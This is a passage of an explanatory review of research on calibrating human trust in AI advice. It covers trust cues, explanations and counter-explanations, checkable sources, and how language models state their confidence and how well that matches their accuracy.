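A simpler approach compares the abilities of the user and the AI under current conditions instead of on each case. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define undertrust as a user's belief that they are better at a task than the AI when the AI is actually better. A program can infer this belief from the user's decision to do the task by hand, but which of them is better has to be measured. When the belief doesn't match the measurement, the program shows a *trust calibration cue*, a brief signal that prompts the user to think again.

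Their participants had to check road images for potholes and could inspect each image themselves or leave it to a drone. The first experiment, with 116 participants, tested only overtrust. A simulated thunderstorm cut the drone's accuracy from 90% to 50%, and an on-screen gauge showed the drop. During the storm, participants without cues did only 22% of inspections themselves. Those who saw the words "This choice might not be a good idea" after relying on the drone did 63% themselves. They were also more accurate, at 72% against 60%, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the experiment's five groups.

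The second experiment in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) also tested undertrust. Of its 70 participants, 35 began in a storm and then flew into fine weather, where the drone's accuracy rose to 88%. People in a pre-test were right 83% of the time in fine weather, so the program treated the drone as the better inspector. The cue appeared when a participant chose to inspect by hand and had also done so at at least one of the two previous stops.

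With the cue, the share of inspections done by hand fell from 45% in the storm to 22% in fine weather, compared with a fall from 46% to 32% without it. Only the first drop was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the cue caused the difference, because the groups had just 14 and 21 people, and Okamura and Yamada tested each group's change separately instead of comparing the two drops. The extra reliance also brought little benefit, since both groups were about equally good at telling potholes from intact road in fine weather.

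One reason may be that the drone was only slightly better than the people. The drone was 88% accurate and the participants averaged 83%. If their errors were independent, the disagreement formula gives the drone a 60% chance of being right when it and a participant disagree. Some people are also better than average. Someone who spots 95% of potholes would get the same cue when they inspect by hand, even though inspecting by hand is the better choice for them.

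Comparing accuracy also leaves out what the mistakes cost. Okamura and Yamada suggest comparing the expected utility of each choice instead:

expected utility = P × (value of success) + (1 − P) × (value of failure)

P is the chance of success. Suppose a correct inspection is worth 1 point whoever does it. A mistake by the user loses 1 point, but a mistake by the drone loses 2, because nobody has looked at the image and the error takes longer to find. At the accuracies above, the drone's expected utility is 0.88 − 0.24 = 0.64 and the user's is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, so the user is right to inspect by hand even though the drone is more accurate. If inspecting by hand takes much longer, the drone could easily be the better choice.

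Two other proposals address whether a cue would help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which decides whether to show a cue by estimating how likely the user is to rely on the AI with and without it. Perkins and colleagues suggest that a robot should sometimes "respect" low trust instead of trying to change it. If a message that should have raised trust has no effect, the user may be frustrated or distracted, and more persuasion would only add to their burden. Perkins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a robot can distinguish these cases from others.

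### A running comparison of trust and trustworthiness

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT* (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust), built a chatbot that keeps one score for the user's trust and another for its own trustworthiness. Five participants used it for hiring tasks, five for financial tasks and five for legal tasks, over a total of 144 logged steps.

The machine score runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of evidence that the system is trustworthy plus half the share that is undecided. Ding and colleagues started with 0.85 in favour, nothing against and 0.15 undecided, which gives 0.925. They chose these values to match the language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. A researcher could then, unseen by the participant, mark an event as positive or negative and rate its severity, and the program combined this with the earlier evidence.

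The human score starts from a questionnaire and then combines the participant's ratings with their decisions to accept or reject responses. The decisions count for about 85% of the new evidence. Their contribution depends on the number of acceptances r and rejections s:

acceptance score = (r + 2 × base rate) / (r + s + 2)

The base rate is the trust assumed before any behaviour has been observed. With a base rate of 0.5, six acceptances and two rejections give a trust value of (6 + 1) / 10, or 0.7.

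The program subtracts the machine score from the human score and compares the difference with a threshold, which was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

| Gap | Classification | Standing message | Planned change to the chatbot's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below minus the threshold | Undertrust | The system performs well in general and the user can rely on it | Correct a flaw, or explain more if the user asks |
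| Within the threshold | Well calibrated | None | None |
| Above the threshold | Overtrust | The system can make mistakes, so the user should check its output | Explain uncertainty and limitations |

This arrangement classed every participant as undertrusting before they had talked to the chatbot. Their starting scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, far below 0.925, although on average they said they were fairly inclined to trust it. A participant would have needed to average above 6 on the questionnaire's 7-point scale to count as well calibrated. Some of the questions also measured privacy concerns and risk aversion, and because the program didn't reverse those answers, more worried participants received higher trust scores.

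A chatbot's good result on a general test isn't evidence that it can analyse a particular employment dispute. Someone cautious about relying on it for such a dispute may be showing good judgement, but the program would tell them that the chatbot performs well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the first machine score should come from performance on the same kind of task. If that isn't possible, the program should leave the user unclassified until it has enough evidence.

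One participant's session shows how hard the gap is to interpret. The participant, who had no legal background, began with a human score of 0.658 and a gap of −0.267. The researcher then introduced a flaw into the chatbot, which cut the machine score to 0.730 and narrowed the gap to −0.072. The participant's trust looked much better calibrated only because the chatbot had got worse.

The reverse can happen when a participant notices a flaw that the researcher didn't mark. The participant rejects the response and the human score falls, but the machine score doesn't, so a correct rejection moves the participant towards the undertrust category. The gap between the scores also doesn't account for whether the participant or the chatbot is more likely to be right. Participants report how confident they are, but the program uses their answers only to help estimate their trust.

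The standing message seems to have had very little effect. When it appeared without a change to the chatbot's responses, the human score stayed the same on 26 of 38 undertrust steps (68%), compared with 19 of 29 well-calibrated steps (66%), where participants saw no message. The claim that a system performs well "in general" gives users nothing to check and doesn't address the response in front of them.

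There is even less evidence about the other responses to undertrust. The chatbot made three corrections at undertrust steps, and the gap narrowed after two of them. Ding and colleagues recommend explanations for undertrust, but their logs contain only one explanation at such a step, and the gap didn't narrow after it. All six corrections made during overtrust narrowed the gap, but this was because the program counts a correction as positive evidence and raises the machine score, so it is little evidence that users judged the chatbot any better afterwards.

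The thresholds didn't work as intended either. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal tasks because they wanted the program to be most sensitive there. Yet the gap crossed the threshold on 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for financial tasks, because participants' gaps were smaller in the legal tasks. Overall, the gap crossed the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, which is too often to give a designer much help in deciding when to step in.

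Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their study can establish little. A researcher assigned the evidence by hand, and the formulas that turned it into scores used values chosen to look plausible in pilot sessions. The method depends on subtracting scores on the human and machine scales from one another, but nobody has checked that 0.7 means the same on both. The researcher also chose when to intervene, and 8 of the 21 interventions came soon after a fall in the participant's trust, so the study can't be used to determine what the interventions caused. In the next version, they plan to automate how evidence is assigned and randomise the type and timing of interventions.

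## Giving reasons when trust is low

A general message that a system performs well, like the one in Ding and colleagues' chatbot, gives a doubtful user nothing to check. A *supporting explanation* instead gives reasons for one recommendation. For example, an assistant that suggests laryngitis might point out that the patient's voice has changed and that he has just had a cold. A doctor who was about to dismiss the suggestion may then reconsider.

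### Checking and persuasion

An explanation can help by giving the doctor something to check. If it cites a cold and a change in voice, the doctor can reread the notes, find both, and see that the diagnosis fits. If the notes mention neither, the doctor has caught an error and has better reason than before to reject the advice.

An explanation can also persuade people who don't check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people often judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds, without engaging deeply with it. People may also assume that a system is trustworthy simply because it gives reasons. This is a particular problem with language models, which can write fluently and convincingly even when they are wrong.

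Explanations can lead users to accept more correct advice by helping them check it or by merely persuading them, but the two differ in their effect when the advice is wrong. The hypothetical user in the first section disagreed with an AI on 100 two-option questions, and the AI was right on 70 of them. If an explanation raised this user's acceptance of correct advice by 20 percentage points through persuasion alone, it might raise acceptance of wrong advice by the same amount.

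| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total inappropriate reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 10% | 70% | 55 |
| The explanation persuades | 60% | 30% | 70% | 63 |
| The user checks the explanation | 60% | 10% | 50% | 69 |

Persuasion alone raises the number of right answers from 55 to 63, because this AI is right in most of the disagreements. A designer who measured only accuracy could therefore mistake persuasion for better judgement. Total inappropriate reliance stays at 70% when the user accepts more advice, whether correct or wrong. It falls only if the user gets better at *discrimination* (telling correct advice from wrong advice).

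### Explaining only when trust is low

Srinivasan and Thomason tested supporting explanations in the same three settings as before: laypeople with the well-calibrated AI, laypeople with the overconfident AI, and doctors with the well-calibrated AI. In each setting, the experiment compared three groups:

- The *never* group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.
- The *always* group also saw an explanation whenever the AI disagreed with their first answer.
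- The *adaptive* group saw an explanation only when their last trust rating was below 5 out of 10.

Each group had 30 people in the science settings and 20 in the medical one. Srinivasan and Thomason chose the threshold of 5 because under-reliance in their earlier sessions was highest below it.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations in advance, one for every possible answer to every problem. The researchers prompted it to make a convincing case in three or four sentences, even if it didn't believe the answer was right. One of them then checked that each explanation supported its answer. The AI's wrong answers therefore came with reasons meant to be just as convincing as those for its right ones. To encourage people to read the explanation, the program made them wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before giving a final answer.

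When trust was low, the adaptive group did better than the never group in all three settings, with 13–31% less under-reliance, 9–38% less total inappropriate reliance, and 10–19% higher accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason don't state whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If under-reliance starts at 60%, for example, a relative reduction of 31% leaves it at about 41%, while a reduction of 31 points leaves it at 29%.

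The explanations helped users resist wrong advice in one setting but may have made them more likely to accept it in another. This follows from the ranges, because subtracting under-reliance from the total leaves over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Where the total fell by 38%, under-reliance fell by at most 31%, so over-reliance must also have fallen, whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes. Where the total fell by only 9%, under-reliance fell by at least 13%. If these figures are percentage points, over-reliance rose by at least 4 points. If they are relative changes, over-reliance must have risen provided that under-reliance was initially more than 2.25 times over-reliance, which is quite possible among people with low trust.

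Persuasion alone probably doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. The disagreement formula in the previous section implies that the well-calibrated AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with a typical layperson, and the overconfident AI in about 47%. If low-trust participants had accepted 31 percentage points more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy in these disagreements would have risen by about 3 points with the well-calibrated AI and fallen by about 2 points with the overconfident one. The reported gains are larger, which suggests that participants got better at choosing which advice to accept.

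The largest improvement came with the overconfident AI, even though low trust in that AI was often reasonable. An explanation for one answer lets the user judge that answer separately, so it can help even when the user is right to be wary of the system. The program responded to low trust whether or not the low trust was justified. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems should also account for the AI's accuracy.

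### Explaining every time

The always group, which saw an explanation at every disagreement, didn't get the same benefits. Doctors in this group were less accurate than doctors who saw no explanations. On the science questions with the well-calibrated AI, constant explanations made low-trust participants reject more correct advice. In the other two settings, constant explanations reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was low, but not across all disagreements.

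Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations also see many misleading ones and stop trusting them. This would fit the experiment's design, in which the AI was wrong in about half of the disagreements. When it was wrong, the participant read a convincing case for its answer and then learned that the answer was incorrect.

A drawback of the adaptive design is that it withholds reasons from users whose trust is moderate or high. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that this selective transparency won't be appropriate everywhere. For example, a hospital might require reasons for every diagnosis.

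Alternatively, the adaptive group may have benefited from seeing fewer explanations than the always group, rather than from seeing them at moments of low trust. No group saw equally few explanations at random moments, so the comparison cannot rule this out.

### Adding reasons for doubt when trust is high

Trying to raise low trust may leave the user trusting the AI too much. Srinivasan and Thomason addressed high trust with *counter-explanations*, which are reasons why the AI's recommendation might be wrong. In one example, the AI correctly suggested that a seven-year-old boy had acute laryngitis. The suggested diagnosis stayed the same, but the counter-explanation was that pain in the right tonsil and under the jaw might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis instead.

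Participants saw counter-explanations only when their last trust rating was above 8. In those cases, over-reliance was 10–23% lower than without them, total inappropriate reliance was 19–36% lower, and accuracy was 8–20% higher. All these differences were statistically significant, though it is again unclear whether the percentages are relative. Showing counter-explanations at every disagreement helped less. With the overconfident AI, high-trust participants who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that appears every time.

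In a further experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason combined supporting explanations and counter-explanations. One group saw a supporting explanation when their trust was below 5, a counter-explanation when it was above 8, and neither in between. Three other groups received only supporting explanations, only counter-explanations, or neither. For budget reasons, the experiment used only the well-calibrated AI. On both the science questions and the diagnoses, the combined group had the highest accuracy and the lowest total inappropriate reliance of the four, so the two kinds of explanation didn't seem to interfere with each other.

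### A test with a real language model

The AI in these experiments was simulated, and a separate language model had written the reasons for its answers. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore repeated the combined test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on the science questions. It worked as follows:

1. The model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step each time.
2. The most common answer became its recommendation, and the share of attempts that reached it became its stated confidence.
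3. If the participant's trust was below 5, the program showed them one of the lines of reasoning that led to the recommendation.
4. If their trust was above 8, it showed them a line of reasoning that led to the other answer, provided that at least one of the ten attempts had reached it.

Thirty people used this version and another 30 used one without explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason give the underlying percentages for this test, so readers can calculate both kinds of change.

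| Measure | Trust level | Without explanations | With explanations | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% | −20.7 | −32% |
| Over-reliance | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% | −14.0 | −25% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% | −15.3 | −18% |
| Accuracy | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% | +9.4 | +16% |

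Participants without explanations accepted correct advice only 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With explanations, the gap was 31.8 points, but participants were still far from reliable at telling good advice from bad.

The table gives under-reliance at low trust but not over-reliance, so it doesn't show whether low-trust users also accepted more of the model's wrong answers. The combined total doesn't settle this, because a fall in over-reliance among high-trust users could hide a rise among low-trust users.

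### Other possible causes of the improvement

The 15-second wait, rather than the explanations themselves, may have produced the benefit. The experiment can't separate the two, because no low-trust group had to wait after seeing the advice without also getting reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason did test a pause without explanations at high trust, asking participants to consider the advice carefully and making them wait 10 seconds before answering. Total inappropriate reliance fell and accuracy rose, although participants got no new information. A pause might also help low-trust users. But waiting can't fully account for the benefit, because the group that always got explanations had the same wait with each one and didn't benefit in the same way.

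Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a different delay for users with low trust. Before showing its advice, the program displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds, although it did no additional reasoning. The researchers expected participants who believed the AI was reasoning more deeply to trust it more appropriately. The message had little effect on total inappropriate reliance and didn't improve accuracy. Participants had no advice to assess during the delay. The result gives designers no reason to fake effort, which may also be manipulative, but it comes from only one experiment, on science questions with the well-calibrated AI.

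A less obvious problem is that the treatment affected which cases counted as low trust. Suppose explanations restore the trust of participants who lost it only because they happened to see an early error. Their ratings rise above 5, so their later decisions no longer count as low-trust cases. Similar participants in the never group stay below 5, and their decisions still count. The low-trust cases in the two groups then come from different kinds of people, even though Srinivasan and Thomason assigned participants to groups at random. This bias could make explanations look better or worse than they are.

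Comparing all disagreements, whatever the participant's trust, avoids this problem. In that comparison, the adaptive group also had lower under-reliance, lower total inappropriate reliance and higher accuracy in all three settings. The differences were smaller, as expected if most of the benefit came at low trust, but they are better evidence that the intervention as a whole helped than the larger differences in low-trust cases alone.

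The number of participants was also small, and even fewer had low trust. Someone who rated the AI at 3 throughout the session could contribute many low-trust cases, so a few people could have skewed the results. To check for this, Srinivasan and Thomason also calculated the measures for each participant with at least three relevant cases, then averaged them. The trends were similar, but most groups then had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust cases to calculate under-reliance or over-reliance, and fewer than five for the total.

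Finally, participants learned the right answer after every problem, so they could discover how often a persuasive explanation accompanied a wrong answer and become more careful. They also had little opportunity to check facts elsewhere, because the instructions told them not to change browser tabs and a warning appeared if they did. A doctor could compare the reasons with the patient's symptoms, but a layperson could only compare a claim about the chemistry of water with what they already knew. Explanations may therefore help less than the experiment suggests where feedback is slow, and more where users can look things up.

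### Explanations for everyone

Other research gives more cause for concern about wrong advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied AI explanations before chatbots were in wide use. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises this work as showing that explanations can lead people to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations more often, without making the person and the AI perform better together. This is the result to expect if explanations work by persuading people.

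Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with language models. In their main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Some responses were right and others wrong, and some included an explanation, clickable sources, or both. Each participant saw a mixture, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature.

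Explanations made participants rely more on Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. An earlier, smaller study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people in each condition, also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw an explanation or sources were also more confident in their own answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. An explanation can therefore keep a user from asking a question that might have exposed a mistake.

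These results are compatible with the benefit that Srinivasan and Thomason found at low trust. Kim and colleagues didn't select participants for low trust, so their experiment is closer to the "always" condition, where constant explanations brought little benefit. But their results show a risk for any system that has to estimate which users distrust it. If its detector were as weak as Srinivasan and Thomason's estimators, the system would often show explanations to people who already trust the AI enough, and these people may then accept more of its mistakes.

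Explanations can also work well for everyone on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants saw an AI's predicted answer either alone or with the probabilities it assigned to the answers, an expert's explanation, or a language model's explanation.

| Support | Agreed with correct predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
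|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model explanation | Above 68.3% | Above 36.2%, but below 50% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both to accept correct predictions and to recover from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong advice fell, which is better than the checking route requires, namely that it not rise. Participants also rated these explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust. Still, they recovered from wrong predictions less than half the time.

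The type of question may explain much of the difference from Kim and colleagues' results. An LSAT question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. In an earlier part of their study, Kim and colleagues asked people whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. A reader can't confirm an explanation of that answer without knowing the law or looking it up. Even on the LSAT, however, the expert explanations were less effective than the language model's, so an explanation also has to help the reader check the answer.

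### What makes an explanation checkable

Sources are the most direct way to let users check a factual claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, clickable sources increased reliance on Theta's correct answers and reduced reliance on its wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more than sources did, so they would suit a designer who wanted only to raise acceptance, but sources are the better choice for appropriate reliance.

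A source helps only if it exists, supports the claim and gets read. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in the answers of AI search engines, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented sources. They also cite an experiment in which participants rarely clicked on links. A link that nobody opens may persuade users simply by making an answer look more credible. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that language models' explanations often contain invented details and may therefore be unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

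An assistant can name an authority without providing a source. Biswas and Lin give the example of a chatbot that cites an agency's "official notice" to claim that applications close on Friday. The phrase suggests evidence, but the user needs a link to the notice to check the date. In the real conversations they studied, 31.9% of the assistant's answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin identified these appeals by searching for word patterns, and the saved conversations may not include every source that users saw, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, its size suggests that assistants often mention evidence without showing it.

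Biswas and Lin recall *Mata v. Avianca*, in which an American court punished lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had made up. The decisions looked like evidence a lawyer could check, but such evidence guards against mistakes only when someone checks it.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when verification was more worthwhile. It also cites research in which questions that prompted people to think about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. Putting the evidence next to the claim can reduce the effort. *PaperTrail* (2026) does this with an interface that links claims in answers about scholarly papers to their evidence. Removing the direct answer, so that users have to work from the evidence alone, is less promising. *PaperTrail* cites a controlled study in which this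 reduced over-reliance but often took more time and didn't reliably lead to appropriate reliance.

Worked steps are useful for questions that users can answer by reasoning. Someone who distrusts a total can repeat the additions, and someone who distrusts a legal argument can check whether each conclusion follows from the last. The steps don't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation typically gives evidence for the answer and doesn't necessarily reflect the process inside the model. Sound steps can therefore justify accepting one answer, but they are little evidence of how reliable the model will be on the next.

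Visible inconsistencies give users another chance to catch errors. Kim and colleagues observed that people treated contradictory statements as a sign of unreliability. In the main experiment, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This finding is weaker than the one about sources, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency. The researchers hadn't introduced these inconsistencies deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that designers shouldn't remove every contradiction from an explanation unless they also correct the underlying error.

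An assistant can also look for inconsistencies between its own answers. For example, Llama made ten attempts at each science question. If seven attempts at a question reach one answer and three reach another, the assistant can show the strongest reasoning for each answer and point to the step where the two differ. This gives a doubtful user a specific question to settle, whereas a one-sided argument would leave them to find the weak point themselves.

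The seven-year-old boy's case shows what this could mean in practice. GPT-4o's supporting explanation called acute laryngitis the correct diagnosis and cited hoarseness, a recent cold, fever and pain in the right tonsil and windpipe. It sounds thorough, but it leaves a doctor with two problems. The intake form doesn't actually record hoarseness. It records that the boy's voice had become deeper, softer or hoarse. The explanation also presents the tonsil pain as support for laryngitis, although the counter-explanation uses the same symptom as a reason for doubt. A version that is easier to check might read:

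> **Suggested diagnosis:** acute laryngitis.
>
> **For:** The intake form records a cold in the last two weeks and a voice that has become "deeper, softer, or hoarse".
>
> **Against:** The form also records pain in the right tonsil and under the jaw, which could point to viral pharyngitis.
>
> **Still to check:** The form doesn't specify how the voice has changed. If the boy isn't hoarse, the case for laryngitis is weaker.

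The doctor can compare the symptoms with the form and answer the remaining question by listening to the boy speak.

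## Showing confidence and past accuracy

A doctor on a busy shift may not have time to check an explanation. She can more quickly read an estimate, provided by the designer, of how likely the assistant is to be right on this case or on similar ones.

| Display | Example | What a doubtful user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | "90% confident" | Accept this answer and still reject one given at 60% |
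| A verbal expression | "This is probably laryngitis" | The same, but less precisely |
| Marks on uncertain parts | The dose highlighted in an otherwise plain answer | Check the dose first |
| An accuracy record | "Right in 180 of 200 similar cases" | Compare the record with their own |
| Strengths and weaknesses | "Good on skin conditions, weak on heart conditions" | Decide which questions to bring to the assistant |

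A general reassurance that the system performs well allows none of this, because it is the same for good answers and bad ones.

Showing users the AI's confidence doesn't by itself fix low trust. Every participant in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments saw the AI's stated confidence, and those with low trust still rejected much of its correct advice.

### What a confidence figure has to match

*Confidence calibration* is how closely the confidence an AI states matches how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose three assistants each give 100 answers at each of three confidence levels. The table shows how many of those answers are right.

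| Stated confidence | Well-calibrated assistant | Underconfident assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| 75% | 75 | 88 | 58 |
| 90% | 90 | 97 | 70 |

All three assistants state an average confidence of 75%. The *calibration gap* is average confidence minus accuracy. It is zero for the well-calibrated assistant, about −12 points for the underconfident one and about +17 points for the overconfident one.

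An assistant that is right 70% of the time and says "70%" after every answer has a gap of zero, but its figure doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often use the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The assistant that always says 70% scores 0.21. An assistant that says 90% for half its answers and is right on 90% of them, and says 50% for the rest and is right on 50% of them, has the same overall accuracy but scores 0.17.

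### How well language models' figures match their accuracy

The quality of these figures varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and having the models state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without direct access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

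Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was right 55% of the time, but nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

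Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, but a user who took the model's confidence figures at face value would reject some good advice.

These results come from multiple-choice questions and models that predate autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to how newer models will do on medical advice. Small models may need particular care. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

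*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity carries a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have. They can still record stated confidence and outcomes on their own task, then use those records to adjust the stated confidence before showing it to users. For example, the overconfident assistant in the table above would display 70% whenever the model produced 90%.

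### Confidence in words

Most assistants express doubt in words such as "likely" or "possibly". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should imitate the way people express uncertainty, because this suits conversation. However, people disagree about what these words mean, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) suggests that models also interpret them differently from people. It asked 19 models to assign a number to each of 11 probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions in much the same order as people do, but tended to assign them higher probabilities.

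Suppose a model rates "likely" as meaning 80%, but readers take it to mean 70%. If the model uses the word for answers that are right 80% of the time, readers will trust those answers too little. But the model may not use the word that way, because rating the probability a word conveys is a different task from choosing a word in an answer.

Designers can choose words for expressing confidence based on how people interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to probabilities using a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a large collection of hedges with confidence scores from human raters and a tool that converts hedges to numbers. Either method would correct for how people interpret a hedge on average,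 but not for differences between readers. Putting the number beside the word, as in "likely (about 75%)", would address both problems.

How a system phrases its uncertainty may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### What happens when the figure is wrong

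*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test of miscalibrated confidence, and it used a pre-programmed AI. Participants identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Without help, they were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

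Participants did 10 practice tasks, answered questions about their trust, and then did 30 tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, they received no feedback during practice either. In the second, they read before practice whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned the right answer after each practice task and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. Each experiment had 126 participants, 42 per group.

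| Average stated confidence | Told about calibration and given feedback | Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 4.99 | 16.7% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 5.17 | 27.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 5.22 | 26.8% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |
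| 60% | Yes | 4.42 | 19.7% | 32.1% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 5.01 | 27.3% | 29.1% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 4.42 | 19.6% | 31.6% | 8.0 points |

The switching percentages seem to include tasks where the participant already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. They are therefore not rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, and only comparisons down a column are meaningful.

In the first experiment, participants using the underconfident AI switched to its correct answers 10 percentage points less often than those using the well-calibrated AI, and to its wrong answers about as often. Those using the overconfident AI switched to its correct answers no more often than the well-calibrated group, but to its wrong answers 13 percentage points more often.

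Only 12 of the 42 participants with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Reported trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. The low confidence figures therefore caused people to reject good advice without lowering their opinion of the AI. A trust questionnaire would not have detected this, and a message praising the system would not have addressed it.

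After being told about the miscalibration, about three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less, although these were just as accurate as before. Trust fell even among participants with the underconfident AI, who had in effect read that it was better than it claimed. The well-calibrated group received the same kind of feedback about an equally accurate AI and kept its trust, so seeing the AI make mistakes doesn't by itself explain the loss. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and may take overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

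The disclosure didn't clearly improve participants' decisions. With the overconfident AI, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly. With the underconfident AI, their reliance hardly changed. Everyone in the second experiment received both the statement and the feedback, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

In this study, "well calibrated" meant only that average confidence matched average accuracy, with individual scores varying by up to 15 points around that average. Correct answers weren't guaranteed to have higher scores than wrong ones, and scores that separated the two might have helped users more. Still, the results give designers a good reason to correct a miscalibrated score before users see it, instead of displaying it with a warning.

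### Learning to discount the figure

People can also correct for a miscalibrated confidence figure if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then claimed that one colour had the most dots and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

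The overconfident AI misled people at first. In the first 10 of 50 trials, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% for an AI whose confidence was not shifted up or down. In the last 10 trials, they accepted only 19% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with an equation:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

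Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the participant responds to differences in confidence. When the AI states 50%, the last term is zero, so b alone determines v. Participants with the overconfident AI began with a b of 0.62, so they treated a stated 50% as about 65%. By the end b had fallen to −1.9, and they treated a stated 50% as about 13%. For participants with an underconfident AI, b rose from 0.57 to 2.5, and by the end they treated a stated 50% as about 92%.

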